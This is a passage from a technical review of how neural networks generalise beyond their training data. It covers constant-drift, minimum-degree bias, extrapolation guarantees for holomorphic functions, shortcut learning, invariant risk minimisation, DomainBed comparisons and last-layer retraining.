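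Kang and colleagues used models that predict both a value and its uncertainty to rule out the explanation that unfamiliar inputs make all outputs smaller. For these models, the best constant prediction has a large uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became less familiar.

They traced the drift to the inner layers. The weights of a trained layer respond strongly to the few directions that the features of training images occupy. Features of unfamiliar images line up less well with those directions, so the signal shrinks from one layer to the next. The biases, which are constants added by each layer, then dominate the output. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to $c^*$.

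The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker than it looks. That experiment kept only the out-of-distribution reviews that the model had misclassified, in order to make the shift larger. Models are often less confident about inputs they get wrong, even familiar ones, so this selection would probably bring the predictions closer to the constant even without a shift. The image experiments don't have this problem.

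There are exceptions. When the researchers altered digits to mislead a classifier, its features grew larger and its predictions moved away from the constant. In a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur had the usual effect, but scattered noisy pixels made the model predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### How both patterns can hold

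Growth in a straight line and drift to a constant look incompatible, but an input can be far from the data in more than one way. Consider a network with two inputs that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2 + 3\max(0, x_1)$$

The output is 5 at the input $(1, 0)$ and 302 at $(100, 0)$. At $(0, 1)$, which is as far from the origin as $(1, 0)$ but in a direction the unit doesn't respond to, the output is just the constant, 2. The output follows a straight line along both rays, with a slope of 3 along the first and 0 along the second, so the output along each is compatible with Theorem 1.

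Noise, blur and changes of style alter an image's content but keep its pixel values within a limited range, so they are more like a move from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ than a move to $(100, 0)$. Kang and colleagues' theoretical results also concern inputs of limited size. They prove that, in deep ReLU networks without biases, gradient descent with tiny steps favours weights that pass on a strong signal only if the features lie in a narrow set of directions. They hypothesise, with support from experiments but no proof, that the features of unfamiliar inputs tend to lie outside those directions.

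Rocha and colleagues accept the drift as a counterexample to unlimited growth, and limit their claim to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation, a common step that rescales the signal inside a network. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without it. A network with bounded outputs can also still be very confident far from its training data. If one class's score grows by 3 for every unit of distance and another's by 2, the scores differ by 100 at a distance of 100, and the classifier gives the first class a probability of almost 1. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident in this way.

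A constant prediction is seldom correct, so drifting towards one is not successful generalisation, but it can still lead to the right decision. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten image classes in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining to answer earned nothing. They trained a network to predict the points for each choice. The best constant prediction is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ for any label and 0 for declining. As they added noise to the images, the network declined more and more often, although no training image had contained such noise. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined, and its score fell further and further behind. Both networks drifted towards their constants, but only the constant of the network trained to predict points suited the task.

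### The lowest-degree polynomial that fits

When inputs consist of yes-or-no values, the unseen ones are combinations that never occurred in training, rather than points far away from the data. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe and colleagues work out what several kinds of network predict for such combinations. They code each value as $+1$ or $-1$, so any function of the inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products such as $x_2$, $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 x_3 x_4$. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it.

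Suppose the target is $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1$ is always $+1$ in training. For every value of $a$, the function

$$(1 - a)\,x_2 + a\,x_1 x_2$$

fits the data perfectly. The true function has $a = 1$. Many networks end up near $a = 0$, which means that they have learned $x_2$. Whenever $x_1 = -1$, the truth is $-x_2$, so this answer is wrong on every input that training left out.

Abbe and colleagues call this a minimum-degree bias. Among all functions that fit, the network approaches the one with the least weight on the highest-degree products, then the least on the next highest, and so on. The result can be odd. Take a majority vote of three people in which the first two never both voted no in training. The true function and the lowest-degree function that fits are

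$$\tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1 x_2 x_3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1 x_3 - x_2 x_3)$$

The majority function and the lowest-degree function agree on every vote in the training data. They differ when the first two voters both vote no. The majority is then $-1$ whatever the third voter does, but the lowest-degree function gives $+1$ if the third votes yes and $-3$ if the third votes no.

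They prove that the bias exists in the random-features model, which approximates a wide network in the fixed-kernel regime. Its hidden units have random, fixed weights, and training changes only the output weights. With $d$ inputs, the typical unit contains so little of any given product of degree $k$ that learning the product requires output weights whose squared length is at least of the order of $d^k$. With 100 inputs, this bound is about 100 for $x_2$ and 10,000 for $x_1 x_2$. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, so it learns mostly $x_2$ rather than $x_1 x_2$. The theorem requires a suitable activation function; with squaring units, for example, degree 1 has no advantage over degree 2.

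They also trained small transformers on 15 inputs, using every combination outside the excluded region. For the target $x_0 x_1$, the training data never included cases where both $x_0$ and $x_1$ were $-1$, and the transformer learned a function very close to $x_0 + x_1 - 1$. When both are $-1$, this function gives $-3$ instead of 1. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers showed a weaker bias and kept part of the correct product, and very large learning rates weakened the bias further.

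The bias is less reliable in transformers where each position can use only earlier positions, as in most language models. One such model, which also had no explicit position codes, was trained with the first input frozen at $+1$ and the product of the first two inputs as the target. The average value of $a$ was 0.55. When the first input is $-1$, the output is therefore $0.45 - 0.55 = -0.10$ times the second input, which has the right sign but is far too small in magnitude. The model showed almost no such departure from the bias for most other placements of the two inputs, and adding position codes reduced $a$ to 0.17 for this placement.

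The number of irrelevant inputs also mattered. When the target was the product of four inputs, one of them frozen, and there were no other inputs, a transformer almost recovered the true function. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the bias.

These results support the second premise, since the method and the design determined which function the network learned among those that fit the data equally well. They are weaker evidence for the third. If $x_1$ is a switch that has no effect and the true function is $x_2$, the same network, trained on the same examples, gives the correct output for every unseen input. A preference for low degree is a form of Occam's razor, and it fails when an input that never varied in training affects the output. Abbe and colleagues also connect this preference to failures on longer problems, and they reduce it by adding a penalty that favours symmetric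 functions.

### Must a network have the exact form?

Rocha and colleagues conclude from failures like the one on $x^2$ that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. They call this criterion exactness at inference. The system's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process so that the two agree on every admissible input by construction. A program that multiplies $x$ by itself meets the criterion for $x^2$, apart from rounding errors, but a ReLU network with a thousand tiny straight pieces does not, however small its error between the training examples.

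ReLU networks extrapolate some functions well and others badly. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ over an interval that includes zero extrapolates with practically no error, because the function consists of two straight pieces. The training data must also cover part of every piece. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three of the teeth won't produce the other forty-seven.

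The criterion also applies to parts of a system. By their account, an output is limited by every fitted component it depends on, and by no others. For example, a Hamiltonian neural network learns the energy function of a physical system, then uses the equations of mechanics to predict how the system will move. They argue that the network conserves its learned energy exactly, even if it has learned the true energy badly, but that errors in the learned energy make its predicted trajectories wrong.

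Small errors matter most when a system applies a fitted step many times. If each step doubles the existing error and adds 0.0001 of its own, the total error after twenty steps is about 105.

The criterion is hard to dispute as a condition for exact answers everywhere, because it nearly restates what exact agreement means. But it is too strong as a condition for useful answers outside the training data, since an approximation can have the wrong form and still be accurate well beyond its examples. Rocha and colleagues' GELU network tracked $x^2$ more closely than the other two between $-6$ and 6, twice the training range, though its straight tails diverged from the curve farther out. The question is how far from the data an approximation can stay accurate, and under what assumptions.

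### Guarantees for very smooth functions

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, give an answer for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that they can be extended to complex numbers and still be differentiated. Examples include sines, exponentials, polynomials, and the solutions of many physical equations as functions of their parameters. If two holomorphic functions agree on an interval, they agree wherever both remain holomorphic. Assuming that the target function is holomorphic therefore rules out some of the alternatives that make extrapolation look hopeless, such as a curve that follows the sine up to $\pi$ and then becomes a straight line.

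It doesn't rule out all of them. The sine and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial are both holomorphic, so a learner with noisy data could still confuse them. Adcock and colleagues therefore need a bound on how quickly near-agreement can break down. For a class of candidate functions, they define the worst ratio of a difference in the test region to a difference in the training region:

$$\Delta = \sup_{g_1 \neq g_2} \frac{\text{largest difference between } g_1 \text{ and } g_2 \text{ in the test region}}{\text{root-mean-square difference between } g_1 \text{ and } g_2 \text{ in training}}$$

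If $\Delta$ is 20, two candidates that differ by 0.001 in training can differ by at most 0.02 anywhere in the test region. Adcock and colleagues show that $\Delta$ stays below $\sqrt{k}$ for suitable polynomials with at most $k$ terms, so those with at most 400 terms keep it below 20. The usual bounds for distribution shift instead add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and more examples do not remove this penalty.

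In the main theorem, each input is uniform between $-1$ and 1 in training, and the test inputs may come from any distribution on a larger box. With $m$ examples, the error is at most of the order of

$$m^{\,1 - 1/p}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, an allowance for noise and, for networks, a negligible term. The number $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets a trade-off. Smaller values make the error fall faster but shrink the box. If the box extends to $\omega$ in every direction, the condition is

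$$\omega < \frac12\left(r + \frac1r\right), \qquad r = R^{\,p/(2-p)}$$

where $R$ measures how far the function stays holomorphic when one stretches all its inputs together. The function $1/(8 - x)$, for instance, blows up at 8, so its $R$ can be anything below 8. The table shows how far the guarantee reaches for different values of $R$, with the training range ending at 1.

| Function stays holomorphic to | Reach if the error falls as $1/m$ | Reach if the error falls as $1/m^2$ |
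|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| 27 | 1.67 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 1.45 |

The reach beyond the training box is modest in each direction, but in many dimensions it adds a large volume. A box that extends to 1.25 in each of 100 dimensions has about five billion times the volume of the training box, so almost all of it lies outside the training support. The box can extend much further along inputs that have little influence on the function. If the influence of successive inputs falls quickly enough, the box can keep widening from one input to the next without limit, although the error then falls more slowly.

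The theorem covers noisy labels, and Adcock and colleagues keep its reach modest so that the extrapolation stays stable. With one input, a polynomial of high degree can extrapolate a holomorphic function further, but it also magnifies noise. For degree 10 and a reach of 1.25, the bound on the magnification is about 10,000.

The guarantee directly challenges the exactness criterion because it holds for tanh networks as well as polynomials. Neither class has to contain the true function for its error outside the training data to fall towards zero as the examples increase. The bound also holds for every test distribution on the box, including one that an adversary chose. Rocha and colleagues could answer that the agreement is never exact and doesn't extend over all inputs. They say that a continuous system would refute their criterion only if its agreement were exact and never degraded under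 such a shift. By that standard, a network whose error outside the data is one part in a billion would still fail to generalise.

The theorem shows that the examples contain enough information to extrapolate this well, given the right assumption about the function, but it does not show that networks trained by SGD do so. Adcock and colleagues designed its networks by hand to imitate polynomials and restricted the weights in the hidden layers to a fixed list of values. The guarantee applies to whichever of these networks has the lowest training loss, and the proof does not show that gradient descent would find it. A ReLU network trained in the ordinary way on $x^2$, which is holomorphic everywhere, still extrapolates in a straight line.

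Their experiments with more ordinary networks are encouraging. A fully connected network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and a network designed for physical simulations learned to solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Both networks' errors on shifted inputs kept falling as the number of training examples grew, though more slowly than their errors on inputs from the training distribution. The general bounds for distribution shift did not guarantee this continued decrease, because the shifted distributions were far from the training distribution.

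## Shortcuts and features that stop working

Image and text classifiers often fail because they rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicted the label in the training data but doesn't in the conditions where people use them. This differs from the failure of a network that continues a curve in the wrong direction, which happens because the new inputs lie outside its training range. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects some examples of shortcuts. In ImageNet, most images labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most images of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

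### Why training finds shortcuts

Training lowers the average loss, and any feature that correlates with the label helps to lower it. As in the identity task, each weight changes in proportion to its input times the error, averaged over the examples. If butterflies usually appear with flowers, this average is large for the flower input, whatever the reason for the association. Butterflies on bare rock push the weight the other way, but a few of them hardly affect the average.

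When two features predict the label equally well, the one with the stronger signal has most of the influence on the model's output. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ and a linear model receives two features, $3y$ and $y$. Both weights start at zero, and each update to the first is three times as large as the update to the second. Training stops when $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which happens at $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The first feature then contributes 0.9 of the output and the second 0.1, so a feature three times as strong has nine times the influence. If the two features later indicate opposite labels, the model predicts the label indicated by the first.

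In a deep network, features also differ in how hard they are to compute. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which they could measure this difficulty. A single threshold on the simple feature separates the two classes. Along a harder feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Each example had one simple feature and 49 banded ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly.

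To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomly shuffled feature values between examples. Shuffling all 49 banded features left the predictions unchanged, while shuffling only the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. A network with 2,000 hidden units relied on one simple feature even when there were 249 banded ones. Yet networks trained without the simple feature learned the banded ones and scored 100 per cent, so they had enough examples and capacity. For one-hidden-layer networks and a simplified version of the data, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the banded feature barely move from their starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general definition of the bias for such networks.

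The preference persisted when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In another experiment, the simple feature was right for only 95 per cent of examples, while the banded features, now with seven bands, were still right for all of them. The networks scored about 95 per cent on held-out data and fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled. They fitted 98 per cent or more of the training examples, so they apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the bands. Underspecification can't explain this result, because a network that used the bands would have scored higher on held-out data.

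These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real shortcuts are the simpler features. They found the same pattern with more realistic images, made by placing a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained without the digits.

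### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues tested a similar preference in photographs by making images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually name the shape. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 network followed the shape only 21.4 per cent of the time after ordinary training on ImageNet.

After training on copies of ImageNet repainted in random artistic styles, which remove the original textures, the same kind of network followed the shape 81.4 per cent of the time. So the architecture can learn shape, and the network trained on ordinary photographs learned to rely on texture because texture predicts the label well in them. Training on repainted images reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0 to 60.3 per cent, though part of that drop may reflect the difference in style.

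### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed a small task, Colored MNIST, to study a shortcut under controlled conditions. The network has to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labelled 0, from those from 5 to 9, labelled 1. The researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that reads every digit perfectly is right 75 per cent of the time. Then they colour each image red or green according to its final label. They do this in three ways, which they call environments:

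- In the first training environment, the colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time.
- In the second, it matches 90 per cent of the time.
- In the test environment, it matches only 10 per cent of the time.

Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, with an average accuracy of 85 per cent, but at test it is far worse than guessing. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, and with a network that received only grey images. The last two rows follow from how the task is built.

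| Model | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy at test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Rule that uses only colour | 85 | 10 |
| Rule that reads every digit correctly | 75 | 75 |

The ordinary network mostly followed colour, as expected from a method that minimises training error, because no rule does better on new images from the two training environments. The relation between the whole image and the label changes at test time, as it did with the house prices, but the relation between the digit's shape and the label stays the same. The training environments give a clue to this, because colour is more reliable in one than in the other and shape is equally reliable in both.

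### Features whose meaning stays the same

IRM uses this clue. It looks for a representation $\Phi$, a way of turning inputs into features, for which one classifier $w$ is the best choice in every training environment at once. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

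A representation that keeps only colour violates the condition because a classifier based on colour should be 80 per cent confident in the first environment and 90 per cent in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. A representation that keeps only the digit satisfies the condition, since the right confidence is 75 per cent in both environments. Discarding everything would also satisfy it, so the objective minimises the loss as well.

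The full objective is hard to solve because it contains a separate optimisation for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The penalty is zero if no small increase or decrease in $w$ would lower the loss in any environment. A network that is 85 per cent confident in colour is penalised in both environments, because being less confident would lower its loss in the first and being more confident would lower it in the second. $\lambda$ determines how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

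The idea behind the method comes from the theory of causation. If $Y$ depends on its direct causes through some mechanism, then changing anything else in the system leaves that mechanism intact. Take a swimming pool whose number of visitors, $Y$, depends on the weather, $X_1$, and other influences, and determines how many towels the pool lends, $X_2$. In suitable units, the model is

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

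If $\sigma^2$ is 10, the best linear prediction from both variables puts a weight of 0.91 on the towels and 0.09 on the weather. If the pool then stops lending towels, this prediction becomes very inaccurate. A prediction from the weather alone is less accurate before the change but is unaffected by it.

When $\sigma^2$ rises from 10 in one environment to 20 in another, the best weight for predicting visitors from towels alone rises from 0.95 to 0.98, while the best weight for predicting them from the weather alone stays at 1. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, in models of this kind, a predictor remains the best across all permitted changes exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$. They prove that IRM can find such predictors for linear models given enough sufficiently varied training environments, but they don't prove this for non-linear models.

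### When invariance in training isn't enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, the invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the relation of $d_e$ other features to the label varies. They assume unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, it relies on features whose relation to the label varies, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

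Two environments are enough for Colored MNIST, where only one feature varies. But photographs from different places can differ in lighting, vegetation, camera angle and much else, and a data set rarely covers more than a few places.

"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that some non-linear predictors come very close to minimising IRM's penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training environments, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. If the varying features have the opposite relation to the label in that environment, such a predictor is almost always wrong. This is possible because IRM's penalty, like the training loss, only measures behaviour on inputs that occur in training. The proof shows that a low value of IRM's objective does not guarantee generalisation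 to new environments, but it does not show that gradient descent would find one of these predictors.

In experiments, IRM has proved fragile even on coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used a version of the task with two colours for each label, and split the training data into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either split, although a network that saw grey images solved the task perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour was the reliable feature and the digit was the one that varied. The penalised version of IRM failed most clearly in that setting.

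### Ordinary training as a rival

IRM is one of many methods for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several domains (also called environments) and has to work in a new one. Some of these methods push the features towards the same distribution in every domain, and others give more weight to the domain with the largest error. The usual baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all the domains and minimises the average loss.

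Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared nine methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, contained seven image collections, including Colored MNIST, photographs from wildlife cameras in different places, and objects shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They hid each domain in turn, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried the same number of combinations of settings for each method and trained 45,900 networks in total.

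With settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0 per cent, compared with 67.2 for the best method and 66.0 for IRM. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as crops and shifts in colour, explain much of ERM's strong results. Such changes can remove a shortcut directly, since a network can't use colour, for example, if the colours in its training images vary at random.

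The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. On Colored MNIST, averaged over the three choices of hidden environment, IRM scored 51.8 per cent and ERM 52.0. When the researchers chose the settings using data from the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ERM 58.5. IRM therefore beat ERM on its own showcase task only when the researchers had labelled examples from the test conditions, which IRM is supposed to make unnecessary.

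ERM matched its rivals but still did poorly on some hidden domains. It was right 79.1 per cent of the time when sketches were hidden, compared with 97.8 per cent when photographs were, and it averaged 47.2 per cent on the wildlife cameras. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM is as good as possible or "simply as bad as every other alternative".

Recent papers still treat ERM as a serious competitor. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its strength "a persistent puzzle" and cites a paper from the same year in which ERM++, a better-tuned version, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. In a comparison in *PAPT++* (2026), ERM averaged 68.9 per cent over five increasingly hard test levels, and eight specialised methods averaged between 68.6 and 69.2. All nine fell from about 76 per cent at the easiest level to about 60 at the hardest. The eight methods date from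 2021 or earlier, so the comparison isn't evidence against newer ones.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits two later methods, SWAD and MIRO, with the best results on DomainBed. This seems to conflict with the claim for ERM++, and neither of the papers that repeat these claims includes its own comparison. SWAD favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, rather than searching for invariant features.

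### Mixtures of domains and beyond

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, offer a theoretical reason why ERM is hard to beat. They apply the terms interpolation and extrapolation to whole distributions instead of single inputs. If the training domains have distributions $p^1, \dots, p^E$, a new domain has the form

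$$p^\lambda = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \lambda_e\, p^e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{E} \lambda_e = 1$$

A weighted combination of the training domains is an interpolation, or mixture, if no weight $\lambda_e$ is negative. An extrapolation allows negative weights down to some limit $-\alpha$.

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in the first training environment and 90 per cent in the second, so any mixture of the two falls between those rates. In the test environment the rate is 10 per cent. Reaching it takes a weight of 8 on the first environment and $-7$ on the second, since $8 \times 0.8 - 7 \times 0.9 = 0.1$, so the test environment is an extrapolation in this sense, though a very large one.

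A single test doesn't bring out the difference between the two tasks. The loss on a mixture is an average of the losses on its parts, so the hardest mixture is always just the hardest training domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore study a game with $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner chooses parameters $\hat\beta_t$, an adversary chooses the weights of a new domain, and the learner suffers that domain's average loss $f_t(\hat\beta_t)$. The measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight:

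$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\hat\beta_t) - \min_{\beta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta)$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed choice. For mixtures, the adversary can always force regret of the order of $\log T$, so no method can guarantee a better rate. ERM, which in each round chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss on all the domains so far, achieves this rate and is therefore minimax-optimal.

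Negative weights make the game much harder because subtracting one bowl-shaped loss from another may not leave a bowl. For instance, $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4 + \tfrac12\beta^2$ each have a single lowest point at zero, but weights of 2 and $-1$ combine them into $\tfrac32\beta^2 - \beta^4$, which has a dip at zero and falls without limit on both sides. No deterministic method can make regret grow more slowly than $T$ if the adversary can react to the learner's choices. Slower growth is possible when the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, but achieving it is NP-hard. The proof shows that a fast method for this game would also give a fast approximation to a graph problem, and computer scientists believe no such approximation exists.

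The gap is smaller if we ignore the difficulty of computation. The lowest achievable regret against the fixed sequence is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. ERM with random noise added to the loss achieves this if it is given the solution to the hard optimisation problem in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the regret per round is about 0.001 for mixtures and 0.01 for extrapolation.

The theorem assumes that the loss in every training domain is shaped like a single bowl, which isn't true of neural networks. Low regret also only means doing nearly as well as the best fixed choice, so if every fixed choice does badly on the new domains, the learner does too. The result also depends on the goal being low total loss. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example where someone might prefer a different goal. One rule is wrong 30 per cent of the time in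 every domain, while another is never wrong in half the domains and wrong 50 per cent of the time in the rest. ERM picks the second, whose average error is 25 per cent, although the first has a lower error in the worst domain. No general guarantee is available for an unknown domain, so *Rural Readiness* (2026) aims only to compete with classifiers that do reasonably well in every training domain.

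### Retraining the last layer

A network that follows a shortcut may still have learned the features it should have used. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a collection of images made by pasting land birds and water birds onto photographs of land or water. In 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. The researchers measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy.

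An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent. The same network scored 93.7 per cent on birds against a plain grey background, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on such images. Another network, trained without any images that mismatched bird and background, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 per cent on the original test but 94 per cent on grey backgrounds. So both networks could recognise the birds, but their errors on the original test came from relying on the background instead.

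The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in per cent on two image tasks and two text tasks. Group DRO is a specialised method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups the network performs poorly on, and it requires a group label for every training example.

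| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The new last layer recovered much of the lost accuracy in every task, which supports the view that SGD had learned useful features but weighted them badly. It also lowered accuracy on typical examples, for which the shortcut works. On the bird images, average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent.

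The bird network had already been trained on ImageNet, so some of the features it used to recognise birds may have come from there. To check this, the researchers trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training images, a new last layer could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit matched every time, the original networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer still did well if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. A shortcut that always matches the label and is much easier to learn can therefore keep a network from learning the harder feature properly.

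Texture seems to be a harder case than background. Training a new last layer on the repainted images raised the ImageNet network's preference for shape from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4 per cent. The frozen features contained some information about shape, but apparently either too little or in a form that the last layer's weighted sums couldn't use.

The bird network trained without mismatched images is the hardest case for the sceptic's second premise. The bias of training did determine which feature controlled the output, and that feature was the background. But the same training, together with pretraining on ImageNet, had also produced a bird detector that worked on plain grey backgrounds, which lay outside the support of the Waterbirds training data. No example in the training set could have provided evidence about which of the two features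 to trust. In the retraining experiments, that evidence came from people who already knew which feature would fail and had collected examples in which it did.

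## Broad training data and large models

In the Waterbirds retraining experiments, people had to collect the images in which the bird and background did not match. A large enough collection of web images already contains many such mismatches, along with sketches, paintings and unusual camera angles. Models trained on collections like this make far fewer errors on several tests where earlier networks did poorly. Training on broad data may teach a network features that also work on unfamiliar inputs, or it may just make fewer inputs unfamiliar. Either would raise scores, so researchers have had to change the training data to distinguish between them.

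### Accuracy on the line

The benefit of broad data has to be measured against how ordinary models cope with a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on held-out images from the training distribution and on images from a shifted one. The shifted sets included photographs collected by the same procedure as an older test set, satellite images from later years, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. When the researchers plotted each model's accuracy on one distribution against its accuracy on the other, the points for most shifts fell close to a straight line. The usual theoretical bounds don't predict this, because they allow almost any relation between the two accuracies when the distributions are far apart.

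The line is clearest on a scale that stretches out the percentages near 0 and 100. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, as before, it has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b$$

Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$. A model that scores 75 per cent on familiar data then scores 61 per cent on shifted data, and one that scores 95 per cent on familiar data scores 89 per cent on shifted data. The better model's accuracy still drops, but by 6 percentage points rather than 14.

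On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, the line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation among 219 models. On the satellite images it accounted for 98.4 per cent. The fit was looser on the wildlife camera images, at 88 per cent for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 54 per cent for networks trained from scratch.

Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of its training examples moved it along the line but hardly ever off it. On variants of CIFAR-10, even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images, lay on the same line as deep networks. A sceptic can therefore accept that better models do better on shifted data, since this also holds for a method that relies purely on similarity to stored examples.

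Some shifts broke this relation. Among models that detected tumours with 95 per cent accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. Aguilar and colleagues had earlier found large differences between models trained with different random seeds on a similar task. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation. In a simple theoretical model by Miller and colleagues, the strength of the relation depends on how the shift changes the directions in which the data vary.

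### Rising above the line

If better models automatically do better on shifted data, a high score there may only reflect a high score on familiar data. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as a model's height above the line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

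$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

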